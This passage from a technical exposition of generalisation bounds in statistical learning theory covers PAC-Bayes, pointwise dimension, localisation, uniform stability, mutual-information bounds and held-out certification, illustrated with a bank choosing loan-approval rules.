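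Pour and Ben-David also construct a sequence of classes on which SRM fails for any choice of weights. For every sample size there is a distribution on which SRM almost always returns a rule with a true risk of ½, while the new learner's error is of order (ln n)/√n. This happens even when SRM uses each class's complexity on the actual distribution, so the weights cause the failure.

The learner's guarantee includes an extra factor of ln² n, which is about 85 at 10,000 records. Ignoring constants, the learner therefore beats SRM at that sample size only if the good class has a very small weight or is far simpler on the actual distribution than its VC dimension suggests. The result also depends on how the bank groups the rules. In one of Pour and Ben-David's examples, τ(n) grows like 2<sup>n</sup> even though ERM over all the classes together learns well.

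### PAC-Bayes: a margin for every mixture of rules

If the weights in the bank's score can be any real numbers, a prior spread over all of them gives each single rule probability zero, so the Occam margin is infinite. *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, avoid this by bounding the average gap over a distribution of rules. The bank fixes a prior π before seeing the records. Afterwards it picks a second distribution Q, called the *posterior*, and draws a rule from Q for each applicant. Despite the names, Q need not follow from π by Bayes' rule.

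The bound charges for the distance between the two distributions, measured by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* KL(Q‖π). This is the average of ln(Q(f)/π(f)) over rules drawn from Q, and it is zero if Q = π. In a version that Li and Xu take from the mathematician Olivier Catoni, for any η > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every posterior Q at once,

$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}\big[R(f)-\hat R(f)\big]\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\eta n}+\frac{\eta}{8}.$$

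The proof has three steps. Let gap(f) again stand for R(f) − R̂(f). For a fixed rule f, n·gap(f) is a sum of n independent terms with mean zero, and the lemma behind Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E_S\big[e^{\eta n\,\mathrm{gap}(f)}\big]\le e^{\eta^2 n/8}.$$

Next, average both sides over rules drawn from π. Since π does not depend on the sample, the two averages can change places. By Markov's inequality, the prior average of e<sup>ηn·gap(f)</sup> is then at most e<sup>η²n/8</sup>/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. The last step uses an inequality that holds for any function h and all distributions Q:

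$$\mathbb E_{f\sim Q}[h(f)]\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)+\ln \mathbb E_{f\sim\pi}\big[e^{h(f)}\big].$$

Taking h = ηn·gap and dividing by ηn gives the theorem.

Only the second step involves chance, and it concerns a single number, the average over the prior. If that number is small enough, the bound holds for every posterior at once, including any the bank picks after any amount of searching. *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* (2014) therefore calls PAC-Bayes a continuous union bound.

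The best η depends on Q, which the bank does not know in advance. Li and Xu apply the theorem to a short list of values and take a union bound over the list. With 10,000 records the list has ten values, and the margin becomes

$$\frac54\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(10/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

McAllester's example is a rule that accepts an applicant if a weighted sum of facts is positive. The prior draws every weight from a standard normal distribution, and the posterior is the same distribution shifted to centre on the learned weight vector θ. The divergence is then ‖θ‖²/2, however many weights there are. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.028 when ‖θ‖ is 3, 0.066 when it is 10 and 0.63 when it is 100.

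With a shorter θ, however, the random shifts change more answers. Let x be the vector of facts about an applicant. A rule drawn from the posterior disagrees with θ about that applicant 16% of the time if θ·x/‖x‖ is 1, but only 0.1% of the time if it is 3. The bank therefore gets a good guarantee only if a fairly short θ puts most applicants well away from the borderline. The bank can also use θ itself instead of drawing rules at random, but the guarantee is then weaker. Whenever θ errs, at least half of the drawn rules err too, so the true risk of θ is at most twice the posterior's average.

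### When the prior is bad

The theorem holds even with a bad prior, but the margin can be much larger than a uniform one. If the class is finite and Q puts all its weight on one rule f, the divergence is ln(1/π(f)), the same term as in the Occam bound. The thousandth rule on the vendor's list, with its weight of 2<sup>−1000</sup>, therefore again has a margin of at least 0.19, compared with 0.022 under equal weights. A common form of the PAC-Bayes bound also adds a small term, which *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (2021) works out. With 10,000 records, this term has the same effect as adding about eight bits to the rule's description.

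For some classes, the PAC-Bayes bound can be vacuous even with the best prior. Roi Livni and Shay Moran proved this for thresholds on the natural numbers, in a theorem that *The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) restates. For every procedure that learns these thresholds, there are distributions on which the bound is vacuous for any prior, even one chosen with knowledge of the distribution. The class still has a uniform margin of 0.107 at 10,000 records, because its VC dimension is only 1.

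The imaginary second sample from the proof of Vapnik and Chervonenkis solves this problem. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) allows the prior to depend on the pooled 2n applicants, but not on which applicant in each pair is real. A class of VC dimension d then has an ERM whose divergence from the prior is at most d ln(2n). For thresholds and 10,000 records, this bound is 9.9.

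### How much prior weight lies near a rule?

PAC-Bayes covers a random rule, while the bank usually wants a guarantee for one particular rule f. Li and Xu get one by taking the posterior to be the part of the prior that lies near f. Let B(f, ε) be the set of rules within distance ε of f. The *pointwise dimension* of f at scale ε is

$$\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}.$$

It is small if much of the prior's weight lies near f. If Q is the prior restricted to this ball and rescaled to have total weight 1, then Q(g)/π(g) equals 1/π(B(f, ε)) for every rule g in the ball, so KL(Q‖π) is exactly the pointwise dimension. The distance between two rules is the difference between their generalisation gaps, so replacing the average over the ball with f itself costs at most ε. This gives Li and Xu's *one-shot bound*. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every rule f at once,

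$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\;\le\;\frac54\,\inf_{\varepsilon>0}\left\{\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}+\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}\right\},$$

where M is the number of values of η on the list, ten for 10,000 records. The first term is the approximation error and the second is the price of complexity. Each rule gets the scale ε that suits it best.

The bank cannot measure the distance in this theorem because it does not know the gaps. It can use any larger distance, which makes the balls smaller and the margin wider. In the ten-weight class from the section on covering numbers, moving the weights by r changes the gap by at most 2r. Suppose the prior spreads half its probability evenly over all weight vectors of length at most 1, and the other half over vectors with a single non-zero weight. With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, a typical rule with ten sizeable weights has a margin of 0.078,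 slightly wider than the 0.066 from a single cover. A rule that uses only one fact has a margin of 0.036.

Suppose a rule has one large weight and nine tiny ones, and the nine have a combined length of 0.005. Writing down all ten weights exactly could take any number of bits, so the Occam bound is of no use here. But the rule is close to rules that use only one fact, so its margin under the pointwise dimension bound is 0.047. This bound gives a smaller margin to a rule that is near simple rules, even if the rule is not simple itself.

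Li and Xu also prove a *chained* version, which adds up the pointwise dimension over many scales, as Dudley's integral does with covering numbers:

$$R(f)-\hat R(f)\;\le\; C\left(\inf_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha+\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}}\,d\varepsilon\right\}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2\ln(2n)/\delta)}{n}}\right).$$

The distance between two rules here is the root mean square difference between their losses, with the averages over the sample and over the distribution added under the root. If the pointwise dimension of a rule grows like 1/ε², the chained margin is of order n<sup>−1/2</sup>, up to logarithms, and the one-shot margin in the same distance is of order n<sup>−1/4</sup>. With 10,000 records, the chained margin is about 0.01 and the one-shot margin about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

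### The worst rule pays the covering number

To keep the largest pointwise dimension in the class as low as possible, the bank can take the smallest ε-cover and give each of its N(ε) representatives the same weight. Every ball of radius ε around a rule contains at least one representative, so no rule has a pointwise dimension above ln N(ε).

No prior can do much better. As in the count of representatives for the ten-weight class, pick as many rules as possible that are all more than 2ε apart. There are at least N(2ε) of them, and the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap. The weights of these balls add up to at most 1, so at least one ball has a weight of 1/N(2ε) or less. Together,

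$$\ln N(2\varepsilon)\;\le\;\inf_\pi\,\sup_{f\in F}\,\ln\frac{1}{\pi(B(f,\varepsilon))}\;\le\;\ln N(\varepsilon).$$

Taking the worst case over f thus recovers the metric entropy, up to a factor of two in the radius. A rule-specific bound can be tighter than a covering bound for rules to which the prior gives more weight, but not for all rules at once.

Li and Xu also ask whether their bounds could be much smaller. They show that, for every sample and every prior, the largest complexity term in the one-shot bound is at most twice the largest gap in the class, in either direction. At a scale equal to the greatest distance between any two rules, every ball contains the whole class and has weight 1, and two gaps can differ by at most twice the largest one. This argument depends on defining distance by the gaps, which are unknown, so the bank cannot use it to calculate a bound.

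The chained bound is of the right order on some problems but too large on others. For example, suppose 1% of applicants belong to rare types, there are far more rare types than records, and the rules differ only in how they treat these types. Then the largest gap and the one-shot complexity term are of order 1%, but the chained term is of order 10%, the square root of 1%.

These comparisons all concern the worst rule in the class. Li and Xu acknowledge that no matching lower bound can hold for each rule separately. If everybody repays, the rule that accepts everyone never errs, so its gap is zero on every sample. Its chained complexity term is still positive when the class contains every rule on a finite set of types and the prior weights them equally. The pointwise dimension depends on the rule and the prior, but it does not measure the rule's actual gap.

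The pointwise dimension is also hard to compute. If it equals D, estimating the weight of the ball by drawing rules from the prior takes about e<sup>D</sup> draws, or 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> when D = 50. Li and Xu therefore derive formulas for particular kinds of rule, especially neural networks.

### Margins that shrink with a rule's own risk

Hoeffding's margin is especially loose for good rules, because their losses vary little. A rule that errs on 1% of applicants has losses with a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. McAllester's form of the Occam bound takes account of this. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every f,

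$$R(f)\;\le\;\hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{2R(f)\,\big(\ln(1/\pi(f))+\ln(1/\delta)\big)}{n}}.$$

The true risk appears on both sides of the inequality, but we can solve for it. For a 20-bit rule that errs on 2% of 10,000 records, this limits the true risk to 3.0%, compared with 4.9% from the Occam bound above. For a rule with no training errors, a direct argument gives an even tighter bound. A rule with true risk r gets all n records right with probability at most e<sup>−rn</sup>. For 20 bits and 10,000 records, this limits the true risk to 0.17%.

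*Localisation* extends this idea to infinite classes. Xu and Zeevi (2020), in *Towards Optimal Problem Dependent Generalization Error Bounds in Statistical Learning Theory*, start from any quantity T(f) between 0 and R that describes a rule, such as its variance or its excess risk. Suppose that, for each level r, a uniform bound with margin ψ(r; δ) holds for the rules with T(f) ≤ r. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule with T(f) above a small cut-off r₀ has a gap of at most

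$$\psi\!\left(2T(f);\ \frac{\delta}{\log_2(2R/r_0)}\right).$$

The proof, called *peeling*, sorts the rules into layers. T(f) lies between r₀ and 2r₀ in the first layer, between 2r₀ and 4r₀ in the second, and so on. A union bound over the layers makes all their uniform bounds hold at once, so each rule gets the bound for its own layer. There are few layers because each is twice as wide as the one before. With R = 1 and r₀ = 1/10,000, the union bound adds 2.7 to ln(1/δ), about as much as four extra bits add in the Occam bound.

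The older method, *local Rademacher complexity*, replaces the function ψ with a single number, the level r* at which ψ(r*) = r*. This loses accuracy when the class is rich. For example, if ψ(r) = r<sup>1/4</sup>/√n, then with n = 10,000 records and a true risk of 10%, and ignoring constants, the older method gives a margin of about 1.5% and Xu and Zeevi's method gives about 0.6%. The two agree only when ψ grows like √r, as it does for classes with a fixed number of parameters.

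A narrower margin for low-variance rules is also a reason to prefer them. Xu and Zeevi design a learner that minimises the training error plus a penalty for the variance of the losses, and prove that it achieves the best possible dependence on the variance for rich classes.

Traditional localisation restricts attention to a smaller region of the class, but its bound uses the same number of dimensions for every rule in that region. Li and Xu use peeling with a measure of the rule's own complexity as T, so the number of dimensions (the pointwise dimension) can also differ from rule to rule.

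### Has the price only moved into the prior?

A prior still restricts the bank's choice in advance to some extent, because the weights add up to at most 1 and the worst rule's margin of error always reflects roughly the full covering number. These bounds also don't determine which rules the bank should favour. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* extends its argument about reversed rules to PAC-Bayes, where the divergence stays the same if the prior and posterior weights move with the reversed rules. SRM can avoid underfitting by including every degree of polynomial, but it prevents overfitting only if the rules it favours happen to suit the problem.

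But choosing a finite class for a uniform bound is a cruder version of the same choice, because it gives equal weight to every rule in the class and zero to all others. If the best rule lies outside the class, the bank has no guarantee for it, whereas a more spread-out prior would give one with a wider margin. If the prior is mistaken, the guarantee still holds, and the bank can see that the margin is wide.

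The bank can protect itself against a bad prior by averaging it with another. For the vendor's list, suppose it averages the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on with equal weights of 1/1,000. Each rule then keeps at least half the weight it has under either prior, so the ln(1/weight) term in its margin rises by at most ln 2, or one bit. With 10,000 records, the first rule's margin rises from 0.014 to 0.015, and the thousandth's falls from 0.19 to 0.023, just above the 0.022 it has under equal weights. Averaging ten priors in the same way adds at most 3.3 bits.

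Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, answers a philosophical form of the objection, that any argument for preferring simple rules must already assume that the truth is simple. The answer defends simplicity as a means to an end. Someone who wants a certificate and a learning guarantee from SRM has to trade off fit against simplicity, whether or not the truth is simple. A simple class here is one with a low VC dimension. With infinitely many classes, the weights must also shrink towards zero, so no prior can treat all the classes alike. The guarantees still depend on the classes and weights the bank chose.

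The bank may not choose the prior after seeing which rule did best. If it could, it would give that rule a weight of 1 and claim Hoeffding's margin for it, which is the mistake that made one of the vendor's worthless rules look good. The prior may depend on the data's distribution, however, and the ideal one does. For a procedure that turns each sample into a posterior, *PAC-Bayes Mini-tutorial* gives the ideal prior as the average of those posteriors over all possible samples. The bank cannot compute this average, and *PAC-Bayesian inductive and transductive learning* works around the same obstacle to get bounds that use only the sample. With the ideal prior, the average divergence measures how much the posterior varies from one sample to the next, and McAllester uses it to bound the procedure's expected loss. If a procedure returns nearly the same posterior for every sample, the divergence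 adds almost nothing to this bound, however rich the class.

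## Can the learning procedure vouch for the decision it returns?

A *stability* bound is a selected-rule bound that depends only on how much the returned rule changes when one record changes. It needs neither a prior nor a measure of the class's complexity.

A procedure has *uniform stability* γ if replacing one record, in any sample, changes the loss of the returned rule on any possible applicant by at most γ. In symbols, for all samples S and S′ that differ in one record and every applicant z,

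$$|\ell(f_S,z)-\ell(f_{S'},z)|\;\le\;\gamma.$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff introduced this condition in *Stability and Generalization* (2002), after work in the 1970s on the stability of nearest-neighbour rules. Suppose the bank's forecast for every applicant is the average share repaid across its 10,000 records. Replacing one record moves that average by at most 1/10,000, so γ = 0.0001. If the bank instead copies the share repaid by the most similar past applicant, replacing one record can move a forecast from 0 to 1, so γ = 1.

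The definition is useless for rules that only accept or reject. Their loss is 0 or 1, so if γ is below 1, replacing one record never changes an answer. Any sample can be turned into any other by replacing its records one at a time, so the procedure must return the same rule for every sample. Stability bounds are therefore useful for rules that output scores, or for rules that answer at random, where the loss is the probability of an error.

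### An average gap of at most γ

Let z′ be a new applicant, and let S<sup>i</sup> be the sample with record z<sub>i</sub> replaced by z′. Since z<sub>i</sub> and z′ are independent draws from the same distribution, exchanging them changes no average:

$$\mathbb E[R(f_S)]=\mathbb E[\ell(f_S,z')]=\mathbb E[\ell(f_{S^i},z_i)].$$

The training error is the average of ℓ(f<sub>S</sub>, z<sub>i</sub>) over the records, so

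$$\mathbb E\big[R(f_S)-\hat R(f_S)\big]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[\ell(f_{S^i},z_i)-\ell(f_S,z_i)\big]\;\le\;\gamma.$$

Each term compares two samples that differ in one record, so none exceeds γ, as in the proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

### How a penalty makes a procedure stable

The regularised learner that solved the questionnaire problem is stable because of its penalty. Let the decision be a vector w of length at most 1, and let the loss be convex and L-Lipschitz in w. The learner minimises

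$$F_S(w)=\hat R(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2.$$

The penalty makes F<sub>S</sub> curve upwards at least as fast as a parabola. If w is its minimiser, any other vector v therefore has F<sub>S</sub>(v) ≥ F<sub>S</sub>(w) + (λ/2)‖v − w‖². Now replace one record, z<sub>i</sub> by z′, and let w′ be the minimiser for the new sample S′. Applying the inequality once to each sample and adding the results gives

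$$
\begin{aligned}
\lambda\|w-w'\|^2 &\le \big[F_S(w')-F_S(w)\big]+\big[F_{S'}(w)-F_{S'}(w')\big]\\
&= \frac1n\big[\ell(w',z_i)-\ell(w,z_i)+\ell(w,z')-\ell(w',z')\big]\\
&\le \frac{2L}{n}\|w-w'\|.
\end{aligned}
$$

All the other records cancel in the second line. Hence ‖w − w′‖ is at most 2L/(λn), and the loss on any applicant changes by at most

$$\gamma=\frac{2L^2}{\lambda n}.$$

The number of dimensions does not appear. A larger λ makes the procedure more stable but pulls its decision towards zero, so the bank has to balance the two effects. Take L = 1, and let w* be the decision with the lowest true risk. Because the learner minimises F<sub>S</sub>, its training error exceeds that of w* by at most λ/2. On average over samples, its true risk exceeds its training error by at most γ. Together,

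$$\mathbb E[R(f_S)]-R(w^*)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda}{2}+\frac{2}{\lambda n}.$$

The right side is smallest at λ = 2/√n, where it equals 2/√n. With 10,000 records, λ is 0.02, γ is 0.01 and the average excess risk is at most 0.02, however many components the decision has. Guaranteeing an average excess risk of at most 0.05 takes 1,600 records. In 5,000 dimensions, a uniform bound with a margin of 0.05 takes about two million records, ignoring constants.

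Stopping early has a similar effect to a penalty. Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in 2016 that gradient descent is stable if the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough. Under these conditions, if two samples differ in one record, only that record can move their weight vectors further apart, by at most 2L/n times the step size at each step. So γ is at most 2L²/n times the sum of the step sizes. With 10,000 records and L = 1, 500 steps of size 0.1 give γ = 0.01. The bound holds even if the training error is still far from its minimum.

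### From the average to the bank's own sample

An average gap of at most γ doesn't guarantee a small gap on a given sample. The gap could be large and positive on half of all samples and equally large and negative on the other half. Markov's inequality can't rule this out, because it applies only to quantities that are never negative.

Bousquet and Elisseeff obtained a high-probability bound from McDiarmid's inequality. Replacing one record changes the true risk by at most γ and the training error by at most γ + 1/n, so it changes the gap by at most 2γ + 1/n. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

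$$R(f_S)-\hat R(f_S)\;\le\;\gamma+\Big(2\gamma+\frac1n\Big)\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}.$$

With 10,000 records and δ = 0.05, the bank that forecasts the average share gets a margin of 0.037, but the regularised learner with γ = 0.01 gets 2.5. More records don't help, because the best γ shrinks like 1/√n and the bound multiplies it by √n.

It took until 2026 to remove this factor completely. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) replaced γ√n with √γ, using techniques from the study of data privacy. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) reached the same rate more simply, by bounding the gap on the full sample through gaps on smaller samples of m records. The margin is then of order γ√m + 1/√m, which is smallest when m = 1/γ, where it equals 2√γ. Repeating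 this step with a second idea gave a bound proportional to γ, apart from logarithms.

*Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) simplified the proof and removed one of those logarithms. For each record i, the proof retrains the rule with that record replaced and defines g<sub>i</sub> as the new rule's true risk minus its loss on record i, averaged over the replacement. The actual gap is within 2γ of the average of the g<sub>i</sub>. Since record i was not used in the retraining, g<sub>i</sub> has mean zero given all the other records. The g<sub>i</sub> are also only weakly correlated, as the product of two different g<sub>i</sub> averages at most 4γ². The mean square of their average is therefore at most 4γ² + 1/n. With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 records, its typical size is at most about 0.022. The 2002 argument does not use this weak correlation,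 so it would give the same margin even if the sample-dependent parts of the g<sub>i</sub> were all identical.

To control rare samples as well, the 2019 proof splits the records into halves, quarters and so on. There are about log<sub>2</sub> n levels, each of which adds a term of order γ ln(1/δ), and this leaves a factor of ln n. In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, avoided the splitting. They reduced the problem to random signs and bounded an exponential average there by counting the fixed points of a random map. For losses between 0 and L, their result is

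$$\Big(\mathbb E\,\big|R(f_S)-\hat R(f_S)\big|^p\Big)^{1/p}\;\le\;33\,p\,\gamma+L\sqrt{\frac{2p}{n}}\qquad(p\ge 2).$$

Taking p close to ln(1/δ) turns this into a margin of order γ ln(1/δ) + L√(ln(1/δ)/n). The table compares the five bounds for L = 1 and δ = 0.05, omitting constants. Each numerical entry includes a sampling term of order √(ln(1/δ)/n), which would appear even for a rule fixed in advance.

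| Bound | Stability term | n = 10,000, γ = 0.01 | n = 10<sup>8</sup>, γ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002 | γ√(n ln(1/δ)) | 1.75 | 1.73 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(γ ln(1/δ)) | 0.19 | 0.017 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ ln n ln(n/δ) | 1.14 | 0.040 |
| Bousquet and colleagues, 2019 | γ ln n ln(1/δ) | 0.29 | 0.0057 |
| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026 | γ ln(1/δ) | 0.047 | 0.0005 |

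### An optimal order that is still vacuous

No bound that uses only γ, L and n can have a smaller order. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020) had already shown that the gap can be of order γ + L/√n, but only with constant probability. Later in August 2026, Dewasurendra (2026), in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability*, constructed a single stable procedure for which the gap is at least a constant times

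$$\min\{L,\ \gamma p+L\sqrt{p/n}\}$$

with probability at least e<sup>−p</sup>, for every p from 1 up to a fixed fraction of n.

In the bank's terms, each applicant in this construction has an enormous number of irrelevant yes-or-no facts, each decided by a coin toss. On most samples, no fact has the answer "yes" for as many as 62.5% of the applicants on record, and the procedure ignores nearly all of the facts. On a rare sample, exactly one fact reaches that share, and the procedure's forecast depends on it by an amount of order γp. The procedure stays stable because this dependence grows gradually with the number of "yes" answers. The fact is still a coin toss for new applicants, so the true risk doesn't change, but the training error is misleadingly low. The number of facts has to grow exponentially with n, which few real procedures would face. Dewasurendra concludes that a better guarantee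 for a particular procedure must use something besides γ and L, such as the curvature of the loss.

*Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, November 2026) proves matching upper and lower bounds for every n and every p ≥ 1. It also replaces L in the main sampling term with the standard deviation of the returned rule's loss. The whole margin is then of order 1/n if γ and the true risk are both of order 1/n. For ERM with λ-strongly convex losses, which need no penalty, the paper bounds the excess risk by a constant times L² ln(1/δ)/(λn). This settles a question that Shalev-Shwartz and three colleagues raised in 2009.

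With its constants, though, the August bound is no use to a bank with 10,000 records. For γ = 0.01, L = 1 and p = 3, it gives

$$33\times3\times0.01+\sqrt{\tfrac{6}{10{,}000}}=0.99+0.024\approx1.01,$$

when the gap can never exceed 1. The version with a failure probability of 5% gives 4.6. If γ = 1/√n, as for the regularised learner, it falls below 1 only at about 210,000 records, and reaches 0.05 at about 83 million.

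A cruder bound gives a much smaller margin here. Feldman and Vondrák proved in 2018 that the squared gap averages at most 16γ² + 2/n, which is 0.0018 in this example. By Chebyshev's inequality, the gap exceeds √(0.0018/δ) with probability at most δ, so at δ = 0.05 the margin is 0.19. The optimal bound grows more slowly as δ shrinks, but its constant of 33 makes it larger at ordinary failure probabilities.

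### How much does the rule reveal about the sample?

Another way to measure a procedure's dependence on its data is the *mutual information* I(S; f<sub>S</sub>), which is the reduction in uncertainty about the sample when one learns which rule the procedure returned. It equals the average PAC-Bayes divergence under the ideal prior. Russo and Zou (2016) and Xu and Raginsky (2017) used it to bound the average gap:

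$$\Big|\mathbb E\big[R(f_S)-\hat R(f_S)\big]\Big|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,I(S;f_S)}{n}}.$$

Here σ limits how widely a fixed rule's loss can vary, and it is at most ½ for losses between 0 and 1. The proof follows the PAC-Bayes proof but averages over samples instead of using Markov's inequality. This gives the bound I/(ηn) + η/8, which equals √(I/(2n)) at the best η.

The vendor's 1,000 worthless rules show how close the bound can be. The name of the chosen rule carries at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9, units of information, so with 100 records the average gap is at most 0.19. The lowest of the 1,000 training errors is about 34% on average, and the true error is 50%, so the actual average gap is about 0.16.

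But the bound can be infinite for a harmless procedure. If the shares repaid can take any value between 0 and 1, infinitely many digits of their exact average depend on the sample. The mutual information is then infinite, even though the bank that forecasts this average has γ = 1/n.

Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) avoided this with *conditional mutual information* (CMI), which brings back the imaginary second sample. If someone already knows both applicants in each of the n pairs, the rule can reveal only the n coin tosses that decided which of them went into the training sample, which is at most n ln 2 units of information. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap is at most √(2·CMI/n), where CMI is the information the rule gives about the tosses. This bound is 0.37 if the rule reveals a tenth of the tosses and nothing about the others, but rises to a vacuous 1.18 if it reveals them all.

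Livni (2023), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved that a procedure with low true risk on all convex problems must sometimes have mutual information that grows with the number of dimensions. The bound then grows too, even though a regularised learner does not need more records in higher dimensions. Haghifam and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, showed that neither version of the bound, nor PAC-Bayes, can establish the best possible rate for gradient descent on these problems. Adding Gaussian noise to the final weights, a common way to keep the information finite, does not remove this limitation.

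Attias and colleagues (2024) prove in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* that any procedure guaranteeing an excess risk of ε must, on some convex problem, reveal conditional information of order 1/ε² about its sample. For ε = 0.05, that is about 400 units, ignoring constants, and the best learner needs about 400 records. With that many records, the conditional-information bound is a constant that does not shrink as ε does. The bank would need about 1/ε⁴ records, or 160,000, to bring the bound down to ε. Stability arguments prove that regularised learning works on these problems with far fewer records, so a rule can generalise well even when it reveals a lot about its sample.

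### The worst sample counts

Bounds based on uniform stability can be loose, because γ has to cover every possible sample, including samples the bank will almost certainly never see. Suppose the bank considers only two forecasts, that everyone repays in full or that everyone repays nothing, and chooses by ERM. If its records are almost evenly divided, replacing one of them can flip the choice and change the loss on an applicant by 1. So γ is 1 however many records the bank has, even though the union bound for two rules gives a margin of 0.015 with 10,000 records.

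Procedures that fit their data perfectly do no better. Suppose a procedure reaches a training error of 0 on every sample in which no applicant appears twice, whatever the outcomes, and suppose a coin toss decides whether each applicant repays in full or not at all. Every forecast then has a true risk of ½, so the average gap is ½, and γ must be at least ½. For such procedures, Bousquet and colleagues suggest replacing the training error with the *leave-one-out error*, which is computed by testing, on each record, a rule trained without it. They add that proving useful stability for realistic procedures of this kind would take more work.

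Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, gives the example of certain linear regressions with more weights than records, which fit noisy data exactly and still have low true risk. In Katende's proof outline, replacing one record can change their forecasts substantially, but along directions that matter for few new cases. The average loss therefore barely changes, though the full change in forecasts still counts against uniform stability.

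### Stability of neural networks

Training a neural network takes many steps, and a small difference between two runs can grow at each one. Katende follows two runs that differ in one record and supposes that their distance Δ<sub>t</sub> after t steps satisfies

$$\Delta_{t+1}\;\le\;a\,\Delta_t+b,$$

where b is the new difference that the changed record can introduce and a is the factor by which a step can stretch the old one. (Both may vary from step to step.) With b = 0.0001 and a = 0.99, the distance after 1,000 steps is at most 0.01. With a = 1.01, the limit is about 210. Proofs for convex losses rely on a being at most 1, and no such general limit holds for neural networks.

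*Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks* (2026) seeks conditions under which the deep network with the smallest weights that fit the data is stable. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute a limit on the training procedure's sensitivity instead of deriving one. Their software follows the training run with ranges in place of single numbers, which gives a region containing every set of weights the run could have reached with up to k records replaced. The spread of losses within that region limits the sensitivity for all samples close to the real one.

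Sensitivity near one sample does not bound the average gap, because other samples could be worse. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker therefore let U<sub>k</sub> be the limit for samples that differ from the real one in up to k records, and take B to be the largest value of U<sub>k</sub>e<sup>−βk</sup>. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\mathbb E\big[R(f_S)-\hat R(f_S)\big]\;\le\;B\,\exp\!\left(\beta\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\delta)}{2}}+\frac{n\beta^2}{8}\right).$$

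With the default β = 1/√n and δ = 0.05, the exponential factor is 3.9 for any n. For n = 10,000 records, a sample that differs in 100 of them has a weight of 1/e.

In their experiments, the bounds were often orders of magnitude tighter than other proven bounds, but the networks were small. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and for language models, the certificate covered only a classifier trained on top of an existing network. The bounds loosened with more layers and more training steps because the ranges widen at each stage. The theorem also limits the average gap over samples, so it describes the training procedure as a whole and does not certify the particular network that training produced.

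### Changing the procedure or choosing among its results

Unlike a uniform bound, a stability bound depends on the procedure, which includes everything that happens between the records and the final decision.

Changing the rule after training can destroy stability, even if the change makes no further use of the data. Suppose the bank turns a stable score into a decision by accepting everyone above 0.5. Replacing one record might move an applicant's score from 0.499 to 0.501, which changes the loss by 1. Small adjustments to the weights are safe, because moving them by a distance r changes the gap by at most 2Lr. Information bounds remain valid after any later change that doesn't use the records again, because processing the output cannot add information about the sample.

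Choosing among several outputs needs a correction even if each comes from a stable procedure. As Feldman and Vondrák observe, people usually try several settings and keep the one with the best training result. Suppose the bank tries 100 values of λ, all with γ at most 0.01. Changing one record can flip the choice among them, as it did with the two forecasts, so the combined procedure may not be stable. If the bank listed the values in advance, it can instead apply a union bound over the 100 runs, allowing each a failure probability of 0.0005. Chebyshev's margin then rises from 0.19 to 1.9 and becomes vacuous. A margin proportional to ln(1/δ) would grow only by a factor of about 2.5, which is why the better dependence on δ matters despite its constants. If a loan officer looks at the results and then writes a rule that none of the 100 runs returned, the stability bound does not cover that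 rule unless it is close to one that they did return.

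## What does it take to certify a decision after it has been chosen?

The bank can certify even a rule that a loan officer wrote after studying the training results, provided it has set aside some records that no one has seen. The rule does not depend on those records, so Hoeffding's margin applies however the officer arrived at it.

### Fresh records

Suppose the officer's rule errs on 200 of 10,000 held-out records, or 2%. Hoeffding's inequality puts the true risk between 0.64% and 3.36%. The bank can get a much narrower interval because the loss is 0 or 1, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution that depends only on the true risk. A rule with a true risk of 2.29% would make 200 errors or fewer with probability 2.5%, and a rule with a true risk of 1.73% would make 200 or more with probability 2.5%. The *exact binomial interval* therefore runs from 1.73% to 2.29%, about a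 fifth as wide as Hoeffding's.

The difference is largest for rules that make no errors. At 95% confidence, the exact upper limit on their true risk is 0.03%, whereas the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality gives 1.2%.

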